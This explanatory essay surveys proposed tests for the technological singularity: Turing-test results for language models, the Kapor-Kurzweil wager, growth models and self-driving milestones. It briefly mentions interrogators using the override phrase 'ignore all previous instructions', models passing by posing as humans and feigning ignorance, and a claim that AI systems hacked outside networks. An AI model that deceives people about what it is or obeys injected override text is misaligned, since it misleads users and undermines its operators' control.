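# What would count as the arrival of the technological singularity: the proposed tests and their weaknesses

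## What "the singularity" means and what a test of its arrival must do

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history caused by technology, in most versions by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving regularly or the known laws stop working. In 2026 some leading AI executives said the singularity had arrived and others denied it, but they had no agreed test to settle the question. Part of the difficulty is that people use the word for different events.

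### Four definitions

The oldest definition comes second-hand, from Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam's one-sentence account gives no date or mechanism, does not mention intelligent machines, and leaves unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity".

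The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. But a machine that beat every engineer at designing machines might be enough to start the process, even if it was mediocre at everything else. A test could therefore look for either an all-round superior machine or runaway improvement, and the two need not occur together.

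Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, linked the word "singularity" to smarter-than-human machines. He said in an interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as hard to see past as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. His worry was partly professional, because he could no longer set a believable story more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war held back progress.

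*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the longer statement that most later writers start from. It attributes the singularity to the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, which could happen in four ways: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The result is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) described creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". As a test, this sets a higher bar than "greater than human intelligence".

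The best-known definition is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, as quoted in Danaylov's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012), he describes a future period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep in its effects that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil expects humans to merge with their machines as this happens, and he puts the date at 2045, according to the entry on the term at the discussion site LessWrong. The arrival of a period is hard to test for, because the period can be well under way before anyone agrees that it has begun.

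### Three ideas under one word

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted singularity talk into three schools, which he called Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon (unpredictability) and the Intelligence Explosion (runaway self-improvement). Kurzweil's version rests mainly on acceleration and Good's on runaway self-improvement. Vinge combines runaway self-improvement with unpredictability and makes superhuman intelligence the trigger for both. In the interview in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he says that von Neumann had in mind progress so advanced that the situation becomes unknowable, whereas for him the fundamental reason is that technology makes something smarter than a human.

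These three accounts of the singularity conflict. Danaylov reports Yudkowsky's complaint that Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. If those trends do continue as forecast, Kurzweil will be right, but the old models will not have failed, so there will have been no singularity as Vinge describes it.

Other mismatches are possible. If a laboratory built a machine that could outthink any human, but each further improvement took far more effort than the one before, superhuman intelligence would have arrived without an intelligence explosion. If the explosion did happen but the machines kept the goals their designers gave them, an observer might be able to predict much about the result, though not how the machines would achieve it. A large nuclear war would invalidate forecasts of the coming century without any superhuman machines. AISafety.info, a site that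 explains AI safety to newcomers, says that the term "singularity" is used inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers have mostly stopped using it. Executives and journalists still use it, so the ambiguity still matters.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Acceleration is the idea with equations attached, and loose talk about it often runs together two curves that behave very differently. Let A be some measure of technology or output, A₀ its value at the start, and c a positive constant. Exponential growth follows

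dA/dt = cA, which gives A(t) = A₀e^(ct).

In exponential growth, the percentage growth rate c never changes, so every doubling takes the same time, (ln 2)/c. The curve has no special point, and the "knee" where it seems to turn sharply upward depends on the chart's scale. At a growth rate of 5% a year, if the vertical axis covers a range ten times as large, the knee appears 46 years later. Exponential growth can change the world beyond recognition, but the curve gives no reason to pick any one date as the singularity's arrival.

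Hyperbolic growth adds a feedback, so that a larger A also grows at a higher percentage rate:

dA/dt = cA^(1+b), with b greater than zero.

The percentage rate is now cA^b, which rises as A rises. Integrating gives

A(t) = (A₀^(−b) − bct)^(−1/b).

The quantity in the brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(b c A₀^b). At that moment A is infinite. Take A₀ = 1, c = 0.05 and b = 1, so that both curves start out growing at 5% a year and the hyperbolic one reaches infinity in year 20:

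| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.70 | 200 |
| 20 | 2.72 | infinite |

The exponential curve doubles every 14 years, or just under, while the hyperbolic curve doubles in 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and so on.

Nothing physical can follow the hyperbolic curve to its end, because it would have to double infinitely many times before the final date, with the doubling time shrinking toward zero. Real doublings need materials and energy, which are finite, and depend on processes such as pregnancy or building a factory, which take some minimum time. So something the equation leaves out has to take over before the final date. The model must fail by that date at the latest, but we can't infer from the date whether a plateau, a crash or some new kind of growth will follow.

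Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) provide a real case in *Doomsday*. They collected 24 estimates of world population over some two thousand years. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive and would grow faster in percentage terms. Their fit, which corresponds to a b of about 1.01, put infinite population at the year 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years. They announced the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, which has just passed. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

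World population was doubling about every 30 years when the paper came out. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) calculates that, by the formula, it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. For the start of 2026, the fitted equation gives roughly 205 billion people, but the real figure is a little over 8 billion. The case is instructive because the formula worked for so long. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections stayed fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to slip only around 1993. The formula had omitted a factor that then took effect. As Cohen put it, people chose to have fewer children, so the cause was neither famine nor lack of room.

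That curve, which had a singularity in it, made successful predictions for some three decades, yet no singularity followed. This should make us wary of reading an arrival date off a trend fitted to computing power or economic output. Fitting a curve may also hide real changes in the pattern of growth. The physicist Victor Yakovenko, in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, re-examined population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found an early stretch of very slow exponential growth, a gradual shift to faster growth, and a further acceleration around 1700.

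A singularity is also hard to detect early when b is small. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed models from rough sketches to detailed growth economics and concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. This fits the algebra above, because any b above zero gives a finite date. With b = 0.1 in place of 1, the example reaches infinity in year 200. After the first 20 years, however, that curve is at 2.87 and the plain exponential, which has no singularity, is at 2.72. Few measures of technological progress are good enough to detect that gap of about 5%.

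In his conference notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the mathematical analogy as a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". On that reading, the sign of a singularity would be a discontinuity in the rate or kind of change, and a steep curve alone would not be enough.

### Symptoms, preconditions and the arrival

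Vinge also distinguished signs that the singularity is approaching from its arrival, a distinction that later arguments about milestones tend to lose. As the singularity approaches, he wrote in 1993, "we should see more symptoms". Automation would replace higher and higher level jobs, until the old predictions of technological unemployment finally came true. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. When he started writing, an idea could take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the lead time seemed to him more like eighteen months. He allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Other creative fields would run into the trouble that science-fiction writers already had.

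After this list, he turns to "the arrival of the Singularity itself", which he says would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution. The event that set it off would likely be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, whom he imagines protesting that they were only tweaking some parameters. The symptoms he listed are signs of the Singularity's approach, and none of them appears in this passage.

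A precondition must be in place before the singularity can arrive, but it can be in place for years with no arrival. Vinge treated sufficiently powerful computer hardware as a precondition for the route through AI. He thought it probably foolish to expect human-level machines before hardware matched the power of the brain, and he expected the software to take longer still. This condition seemed measurable, but it was hard to predict when it would be met. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought hardware parity was ten to forty years away. One minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another suspected that individual neurons compute so much that the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion.

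The three kinds of evidence support different conclusions. If a true precondition is missing, we can firmly conclude that the singularity has not come, but we can conclude little if it is present. A symptom is useful evidence only to the extent that it is more likely with a singularity on the way than without one, and rising automation is fairly likely either way. Vinge did describe what to expect if no singularity is coming. He wrote that hardware performance should level off, because people would fail to automate the design work that keeps it improving. In 2007 he added that large software projects would fail more and more spectacularly and that demand for advanced chips would disappear. Most proposals for recognising the singularity include no such list of what would count against them.

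### What a test has to do

A usable test must name something that people can observe and date. The definitions above are a poor starting point, because a description such as "greater than human intelligence" must first be turned into a procedure that gives a result. A slow transition would also make the arrival hard to date. In a soft takeoff, as Vinge used the term in 2005, the transition lasts years and people may dispute exactly when it began and ended, so even a perfect definition might identify only the decade of arrival.

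A test can also give a false positive, meaning that it is passed when no singularity has occurred. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence. If a top score were the test of the singularity, it would probably have been passed by 1993.

The opposite error is a false negative, in which the singularity comes and the test misses it. Any test that examines a machine by itself runs this risk, since only one of Vinge's four routes involves a stand-alone computer. He thought amplifying human intelligence might well be the easier route. A group of people linked closely enough to their computers could become superhuman while each computer, tested alone, still failed. Tests of an everyday human skill have a similar weakness, because a superhuman designer of machines might have no use for that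 skill and never acquire it.

A test may also give its result too late to matter. Vinge thought a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. A test that detected only the arrival would then be useful mainly to historians. To give useful warning, a test has to detect an earlier symptom or precondition, which makes false alarms possible. How many false alarms are acceptable in exchange for earlier warning depends on what people would do with the result. A government deciding whether to halt a training run can tolerate more of them than a scholar trying to date the event.

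## A machine that passes for human in conversation

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, published the best-known of the proposed tests in 1950. He wanted to replace the question "can machines think?", which he considered too vague to discuss, with an experiment people could run. He did not design the test to detect a singularity, and Ulam did not write of an "essential singularity" until eight years later.

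### The imitation game

The experiment adapts a parlour game in which a judge uses written answers to work out which of two hidden players is a man and which is a woman. In the machine version, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer, both of which try to seem human. The computer passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Interrogators may raise any subject they can put into words, so the computer would have to imitate people in what Turing called "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor" (quoted in Jones and Bergen, 2026, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*).

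Turing argued that if we cannot tell a machine's answers from a person's, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. He accepted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it failed the test. The test also cannot show that a machine exceeds people, since the best possible result is to be mistaken for one.

Turing left it open who the interrogators should be. He forecast that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. People often treat this as his pass mark, with a machine passing if it fools 30% of interrogators in five minutes of conversation. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on how well machines imitate people, points out that the forecast was separate from his criterion.

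### How it became a test of the singularity

The Turing test entered singularity forecasts mainly through Kurzweil. In an interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he says that in 1999 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, for 2029. He gave the same year for a machine passing the Turing test. In 2024 he told Science Friday that a machine would probably pass sooner, but that he still expected the singularity in 2045. He therefore treats the test as a milestone about 16 years before the singularity.

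In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group Kapor co-founded, if Kapor wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, *Bet 1*, 2002).

The two men needed a much more exact test than Turing's, and KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges interview one computer and three human "foils" by text message. Each judge spends two hours with each of the four, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All four may invent their life stories. The computer has to meet two requirements:

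- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the foils.

The ranking makes the test much harder. The computer would fail if two of the three judges ranked it the least human of the four, even if all three had called it human.

Three judges is a small panel, though. If each judge independently had a 70% chance of catching the computer, it would still fool at least two of them in about 22% of trials. The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer has to pass. If only the first requirement counted, this computer would pass at least one trial out of three about half the time, and all three about 1% of the time.

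In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), an essay on the KurzweilAI site, Kapor explained why he had bet against the machine. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam. But he argued that most of what people know about their bodies, senses and feelings is tacit and never written down, so a machine that learned by scanning books would lack it. Such a machine, he wrote, "cannot fool a smart judge bent on exposing it".

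In 2011 a commenter on Nick Szabo's blog went further than Kurzweil and defined the singularity as "the time in human history when computers first pass the Turing test". The commenter was replying to Szabo, a computer scientist who expected specialised programs to take over work gradually and had called the singularity an incoherent idea. The commenter saw nothing incoherent about it and said that computers would obviously pass the test some day.

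Szabo asked which Turing test the commenter meant, since there are endless possible versions and some are easy. His example was the CAPTCHA, the distorted-letter puzzle that websites use to screen out bots. It is often called a reverse Turing test because a machine does the judging. Software could already solve some CAPTCHAs, and solving them all would create a security problem for website owners rather than a singularity. The commenter then specified skilled interrogators and suitably long conversations. Szabo answered that interrogators' skill varies and has no clear definition. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, had fooled some people four decades earlier, and computing power had doubled many times since without any singularity. He thought passable conversation over a text link was nowhere close to human thought.

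The commenter settled on the Kapor-Kurzweil version of the test and asked Szabo what would convince him that something could think like a human, if a pass was not enough. The question is fair because we mostly judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, and anyone who rejects conversation as evidence should be able to name something better.

The commenter's definition depends on open conversation being AI-complete, meaning that only a machine with general human-level intelligence could manage it. It also depends on such a machine bringing on the singularity at once, or soon enough that both events could be given the same date. Szabo attacked the first assumption. Another reader came close to defending the second, arguing that everything would change once a machine could do nearly anything an average person does through a computer, such as programming or running a business.

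### What happened when language models took the test

Large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, made it possible to check the first assumption. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games with a model.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then at the University of California San Diego, ran more controlled versions. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4, with its most successful prompt, to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the figures were 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. Interrogators judged ELIZA to be human in 22% of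 games in both studies.

These versions were easier for a machine to pass than Turing's, because the interrogator talked to one witness at a time. An interrogator who has only a mental picture of human behaviour for comparison may call nearly everyone human. In Turing's version, the interrogator can compare two witnesses directly and knows that exactly one is a machine. Interrogators correctly identified older language models in this arrangement more than 90% of the time.

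Jones and Bergen announced the results of their own two-witness study in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published it in May 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen and had five minutes before deciding which witness was human. The 1,023 rounds in the analysis had a median of eight messages. The researchers delayed the machines' replies so that speed would not give them away.

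The researchers tested GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and ELIZA for comparison. They included ELIZA to check the interrogators, since people who could not spot it would probably miss the other machines too. Each model without a persona got a short prompt explaining the game and its goal of passing for human. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

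| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | – |

Across both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it. Jones and Bergen think the pass still counts, because every AI system needs some instructions and a developer could train the same manner into the model so that it needed no prompt. But they think the difference shows a limit. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

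More importantly for the singularity, the persona effect shows that the test score is a poor gauge of intelligence. GPT-4.5 scored 37 points higher with a persona than without one, though its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same. Without a persona, GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA, a vastly less capable program.

### Gullible judges

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has called the Turing test a test "of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he adds that text on a screen shows only a small part of intelligence, and that the benchmark keeps changing because what convinces us changes.

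The transcripts give him some support. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked knowledge or reasoning questions, the kind Turing had in mind, in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style, such as a typo. Nearly a quarter of them judged ELIZA, rather than the real person, to be the human.

Gullibility can't fully explain GPT-4.5's score. A judge who believes both the human and the machine can only guess, so the machine would be chosen as the human 50% of the time, and GPT-4.5 was chosen far more often. The interrogators also correctly identified ELIZA as the machine about three times in four. Some reasonably chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that a verdict depends on how well each witness fits the interrogator's idea of people and of machines.

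That explains how a machine can seem more human than a human, but it also makes "indistinguishable" a doubtful description. Anyone who knew about the 73% result could reverse their first impression and be right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen answer that people differ too, so if two real people competed, one might regularly seem more human. Interrogators may also learn, so the same machine could pass in 2025 and fail two years later because people had come to associate slang and typos with chatbots. This is a weakness in the test, since a singularity presumably can't be undone by a change in what people expect of chatbots.

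Kapor's smart judge does worse than he expected. Questions about human experience were among the least effective that interrogators asked, probably because people have written so much about the tacit knowledge they test, such as what it is like to be in love or feel the wind on your face. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for overriding a chatbot's prompt. But few tried this, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

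### Longer tests and the open wager

The obvious defence of the Turing test is that five minutes of small talk between strangers is not a serious version of it. A skilled questioner with hours available could return to earlier answers to look for contradictions, or test whether the witness learns from the conversation.

Jones and Bergen tried part of this by repeating the study with 205 online workers who had to talk for the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. The interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages and still could not pick out the human. The effect of expertise is harder to judge. In the 2023 study, Jones and Bergen found that players who knew more about language models, or had played more games, caught more machines. Neither factor had a consistent effect in the later work, but none of the groups in it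 consisted of specialists. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, expert interrogators and rewards for accuracy to future research.

Other 2026 papers have changed the format of the test. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, several people and several AIs converse and judge one another, because the classic set-up covers only a narrow part of conversation. *Who are you?* is about models that imitate a particular person. Neither paper uses the strongest version of the test, a two-hour interrogation by determined judges, which still has no result.

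The wager therefore remains open. In 2014 the organisers of a University of Reading competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling 33% of judges in five-minute conversations, and The Daily Dot asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil the money. Kurzweil, who stood to gain, posted a transcript and found the chatbot lacking. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims. The San Diego results are far stronger than Goostman's, but they don't meet the wager's terms either. Kurzweil could call a session before 2029, though he would have to find the money for it.

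Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win. Those on the prediction site Metaculus have put the chance at 85% in answer to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, which uses the wager's rules. Their middle estimate for when a machine will pass a long, informed, adversarial test is May 2029, with a range from late 2026 to 2033. Traders on a separate market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, have put the chance at 60%. That market pays out only if the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, declares Kurzweil the winner, so its traders also have to allow for the chance that a capable machine is never properly tested.

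### Raising the bar

A machine has now passed the five-minute conversation test, but nobody dates the singularity from that day, so as a test of the singularity it gave a false positive. Live Science reports that when Elon Musk said in 2026 that the singularity had come, he pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside networks and solved open mathematical problems.

Some people responded to the 2025 result by asking for stricter tests. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of it, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one contributor didn't want anyone to say that AI had passed until it had also done so under further conditions. Kurzweil's own standard has risen too. Under the 2002 rules, a pass counts as demonstrating human-level intelligence. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, he says in a more recent podcast interview that a pass matches only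 an ordinary person, and that human-level AI requires expertise in thousands of fields.

Whether such moves are fair depends on when and why people make them. Anyone who has insisted on two-hour interviews since 2002 hasn't changed their standard. A requirement that appears just as machines approach the old one deserves more suspicion, but it can still be right, because a pass may reveal that a test was easier than anyone had thought, as the persona result did for the five-minute version. We can reasonably ask people who propose a harder test to answer the commenter's question before a machine passes it.

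Four other academics at UC San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, think the standard for AGI has risen too far. In a 2026 Comment in *Nature*, they argued that current language models already are AGI. As Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they define general intelligence as breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each. They reject any single decisive test and propose tiers of evidence, similar to how we judge a person. The lowest tier is adequate conversation, the level of the Turing test. The expert tier requires olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. Above that, the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They judged that the leading models had met the first two.

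Most of their replies to critics apply the principle that we should not demand of a machine what we do not demand of a person. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that nobody thought less of Stephen Hawking's intelligence because he communicated through synthesised speech. Seth, however, says true AGI must be good at all cognitive tasks, and he finds current models weak at commonsense reasoning. The four would answer that nobody is good at everything. But I.J. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass people at every intellectual activity, so Seth's demand is much more reasonable as a standard for the singularity than for AGI.

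An assumption behind the 2011 definition fails whether or not the *Nature* argument is right. If it is right, machines reached general human-level intelligence without bringing on a singularity at the same moment, which contradicts the second assumption. If it is wrong, a machine without general intelligence has passed for human in conversation, so short conversation, at least, is not AI-complete. Kurzweil's scheme is compatible with either case, since he allowed 16 years between the two events. Szabo's question about which test also looks well founded, because the result depended on the prompt, the judges and the number of witnesses.

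A two-hour pass before expert judges would be much better evidence of general intelligence and would make the first assumption hard to resist, but it would be little evidence of whether a machine had surpassed us. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* arguing that the test's focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes discussion of AGI and superintelligence, years after researchers largely dropped the test as a formal benchmark. A contest in seeming human penalises superhuman intelligence. The San Diego interrogators' verdicts were among their most accurate when they judged a witness human for not knowing something, so a machine that knows too much has to feign ignorance.

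A machine far cleverer than its judges could therefore lose, a false negative. Forecasters discussing a related question, *AGI When?*, have raised this possibility for the wager. Developers train their models to be honest and may never build one that will lie about its childhood for two hours. One forecaster recalled a suggestion that Kapor would break the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory because the AI was not "dumb enough".

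## Cars that drive themselves

A conversation test depends on what its judges believe about people and machines. Driving seemed to offer firmer evidence, because anyone watching can see whether a car completes its journey safely. Unlike a text conversation, it also requires making sense of a cluttered scene in any light, predicting what other people are about to do, and acting within a second or so. Drivers must sometimes handle situations that no driving lesson covered.

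### Why driving looked like a sign

In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) named autonomous automobiles and language translation as applications that would make the next few years "profoundly interesting". He expected his audience to eventually achieve everything AI optimists had hoped for. If they failed, he wrote, the problems that remained would be "revelations in themselves". He expected to learn something from self-driving cars whether or not they worked, but he did not propose them as a test of the singularity.

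In February 2020, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed self-driving cars as one of several warning signs that superintelligence was near. His article "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization" appeared in MIT Technology Review, and a critical *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints it in full. He called the signs "canaries", after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. The others were AI that frames its own learning problems, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as a voice assistant that can hold a substantive dialogue.

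Etzioni thought driving was far harder than earlier AI tasks because it requires "life-critical, real-time decisions" about an unpredictable world and the people in it. His example of an atypical situation was a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. He favoured deploying limited self-driving cars as soon as they reduced accidents, but said they would not count as the warning sign he had in mind until they achieved "human-level driving".

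Etzioni left the full Turing test off the list because he thought a pass would show that human-level AI had already arrived, which is too late for a warning. But GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute version in 2025, when no car could yet drive everywhere a person can. Etzioni may have had a tougher version in mind. Even so, the critical reply had complained that he was guessing the order in which technologies would arrive, with no more data than the theorists he accused of speculating, and that complaint looks justified. The reply also questioned his promise of "ample time" to prepare after a canary collapsed. If these abilities are signs that human-level AI is close, there may be little time left.

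Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, suggest a more careful way to choose warning signs. They ask experts to name milestones and then map how those milestones relate in a causal graph. Driving would count as a warning of AGI on such a graph only if it depended on abilities that general intelligence also needs. It would also matter whether engineers could build self-driving cars without those abilities.

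### Which self-driving car?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does everything else |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
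| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a competent person could | Nothing |

The levels describe how the person and the machine divide the work, not how well the machine drives. A slow campus shuttle with nobody at the wheel can be Level 4, while a much more capable car that crosses a continent while its owner supervises is Level 2. Even a Level 5 car may be stopped by a blizzard that would stop a competent driver.

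The date of the milestone therefore depends on how it is worded. Tesla's customers have had cars that steer and control their own speed under supervision since October 2015. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, in a mapped part of the Phoenix area. Nobody has yet built a Level 5 car. Someone who had said that "self-driving cars" would mark the singularity could now argue that it arrived in 2015, that it arrived in 2020, or that it is still to come.

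### From the desert to paid rides

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest over a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered 7.4 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's Stanley won $2 million by finishing in just under seven hours.

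That is an eighteenfold gain in distance in 19 months. Extrapolating from it would have put driverless taxis only a few years away, but they took another 15 years. The desert courses had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic, so they tested perception and control but hardly tested whether a car could predict what other people would do. DARPA added traffic in 2007, in a mock town on a closed military base.

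Robotaxi fleets are now well past the demonstration stage. In February 2026 Waymo said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Tesla started later, in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. By August 2026 a Tesla podcaster estimated the company's robotaxi fleet at more than 900 cars, and Musk replied "True", according to 新浪网's *老马说｜OpenAI称L5自动驾驶仍需十年，马斯克嘲讽* (2026), a Chinese digest of his posts.

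Waymo reports that its cars drove 127 million miles without a driver up to September 2025, with about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than an estimate for human drivers in the same cities. The comparison is the company's own, but a modest error in the estimate could not explain so large a gap. Whether Waymo passes Etzioni's test depends on what "human-level driving" means. It passes in the places where it operates if the phrase means injuring no more people than human drivers do, but it does not pass if the phrase means coping with any road a person could manage.

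Deaths are so rare that even this mileage says little about them. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is λ per mile. The chance that it drives m miles with no death is then e^(−λm). Americans die on the road about once in every 80 million miles driven. For a spotless record to show with 95% confidence that a fleet does better than that, e^(−m/80 million) has to fall to 0.05, which gives

m = 80 million × ln 20 ≈ 240 million miles.

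This weakens the claim that anyone can see whether a car drives itself. A bystander can see that nobody is at the wheel, but judging whether the car is as safe as a person requires statisticians with hundreds of millions of miles of data and an agreed baseline for human drivers.

### The 25-fold claim

On 21 November 2026 Tesla began sending version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) to a first group of customers, claiming a 25-fold safety improvement. The next day Elon Musk responded to the claim with "Welcome to the singularity", according to *Welcome to the Singularity*, a post by srmanuel (2026) on the forum Free Republic. This is a forum user's paraphrase, so the link to driving is not firmly established. *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, a French podcast by Zoom Tech, connects a singularity post by Musk that day with the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.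 Both accounts could be right, because srmanuel describes more than one post.

The 25-fold figure compares V15 with V14, the previous version of the same software, not with human drivers. It is based on critical interventions, when the person at the wheel has to step in. 新浪财经's *盼了好久的FSD V15，真有25倍安全那么神吗？* (2026) explains that this differs from an accident rate. The column adds that many people first took the gain to be 25%, until Musk corrected them. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, notes that Tesla does not disclose how far V14 went between critical interventions, or under what conditions.

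*Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) relays an estimate from Electrek, an electric-vehicle site, that V15 would go roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions. Given the claimed 25-fold improvement, that implies about 2,000 miles for V14. US police record a crash about once every 500,000 miles. If one critical intervention in ten prevents such a crash, V15 without human supervision would crash about as often as ordinary drivers do. If one in two does, it would crash five times as often. Without knowing that fraction, we can't use the 25-fold figure to compare V15 with human drivers.

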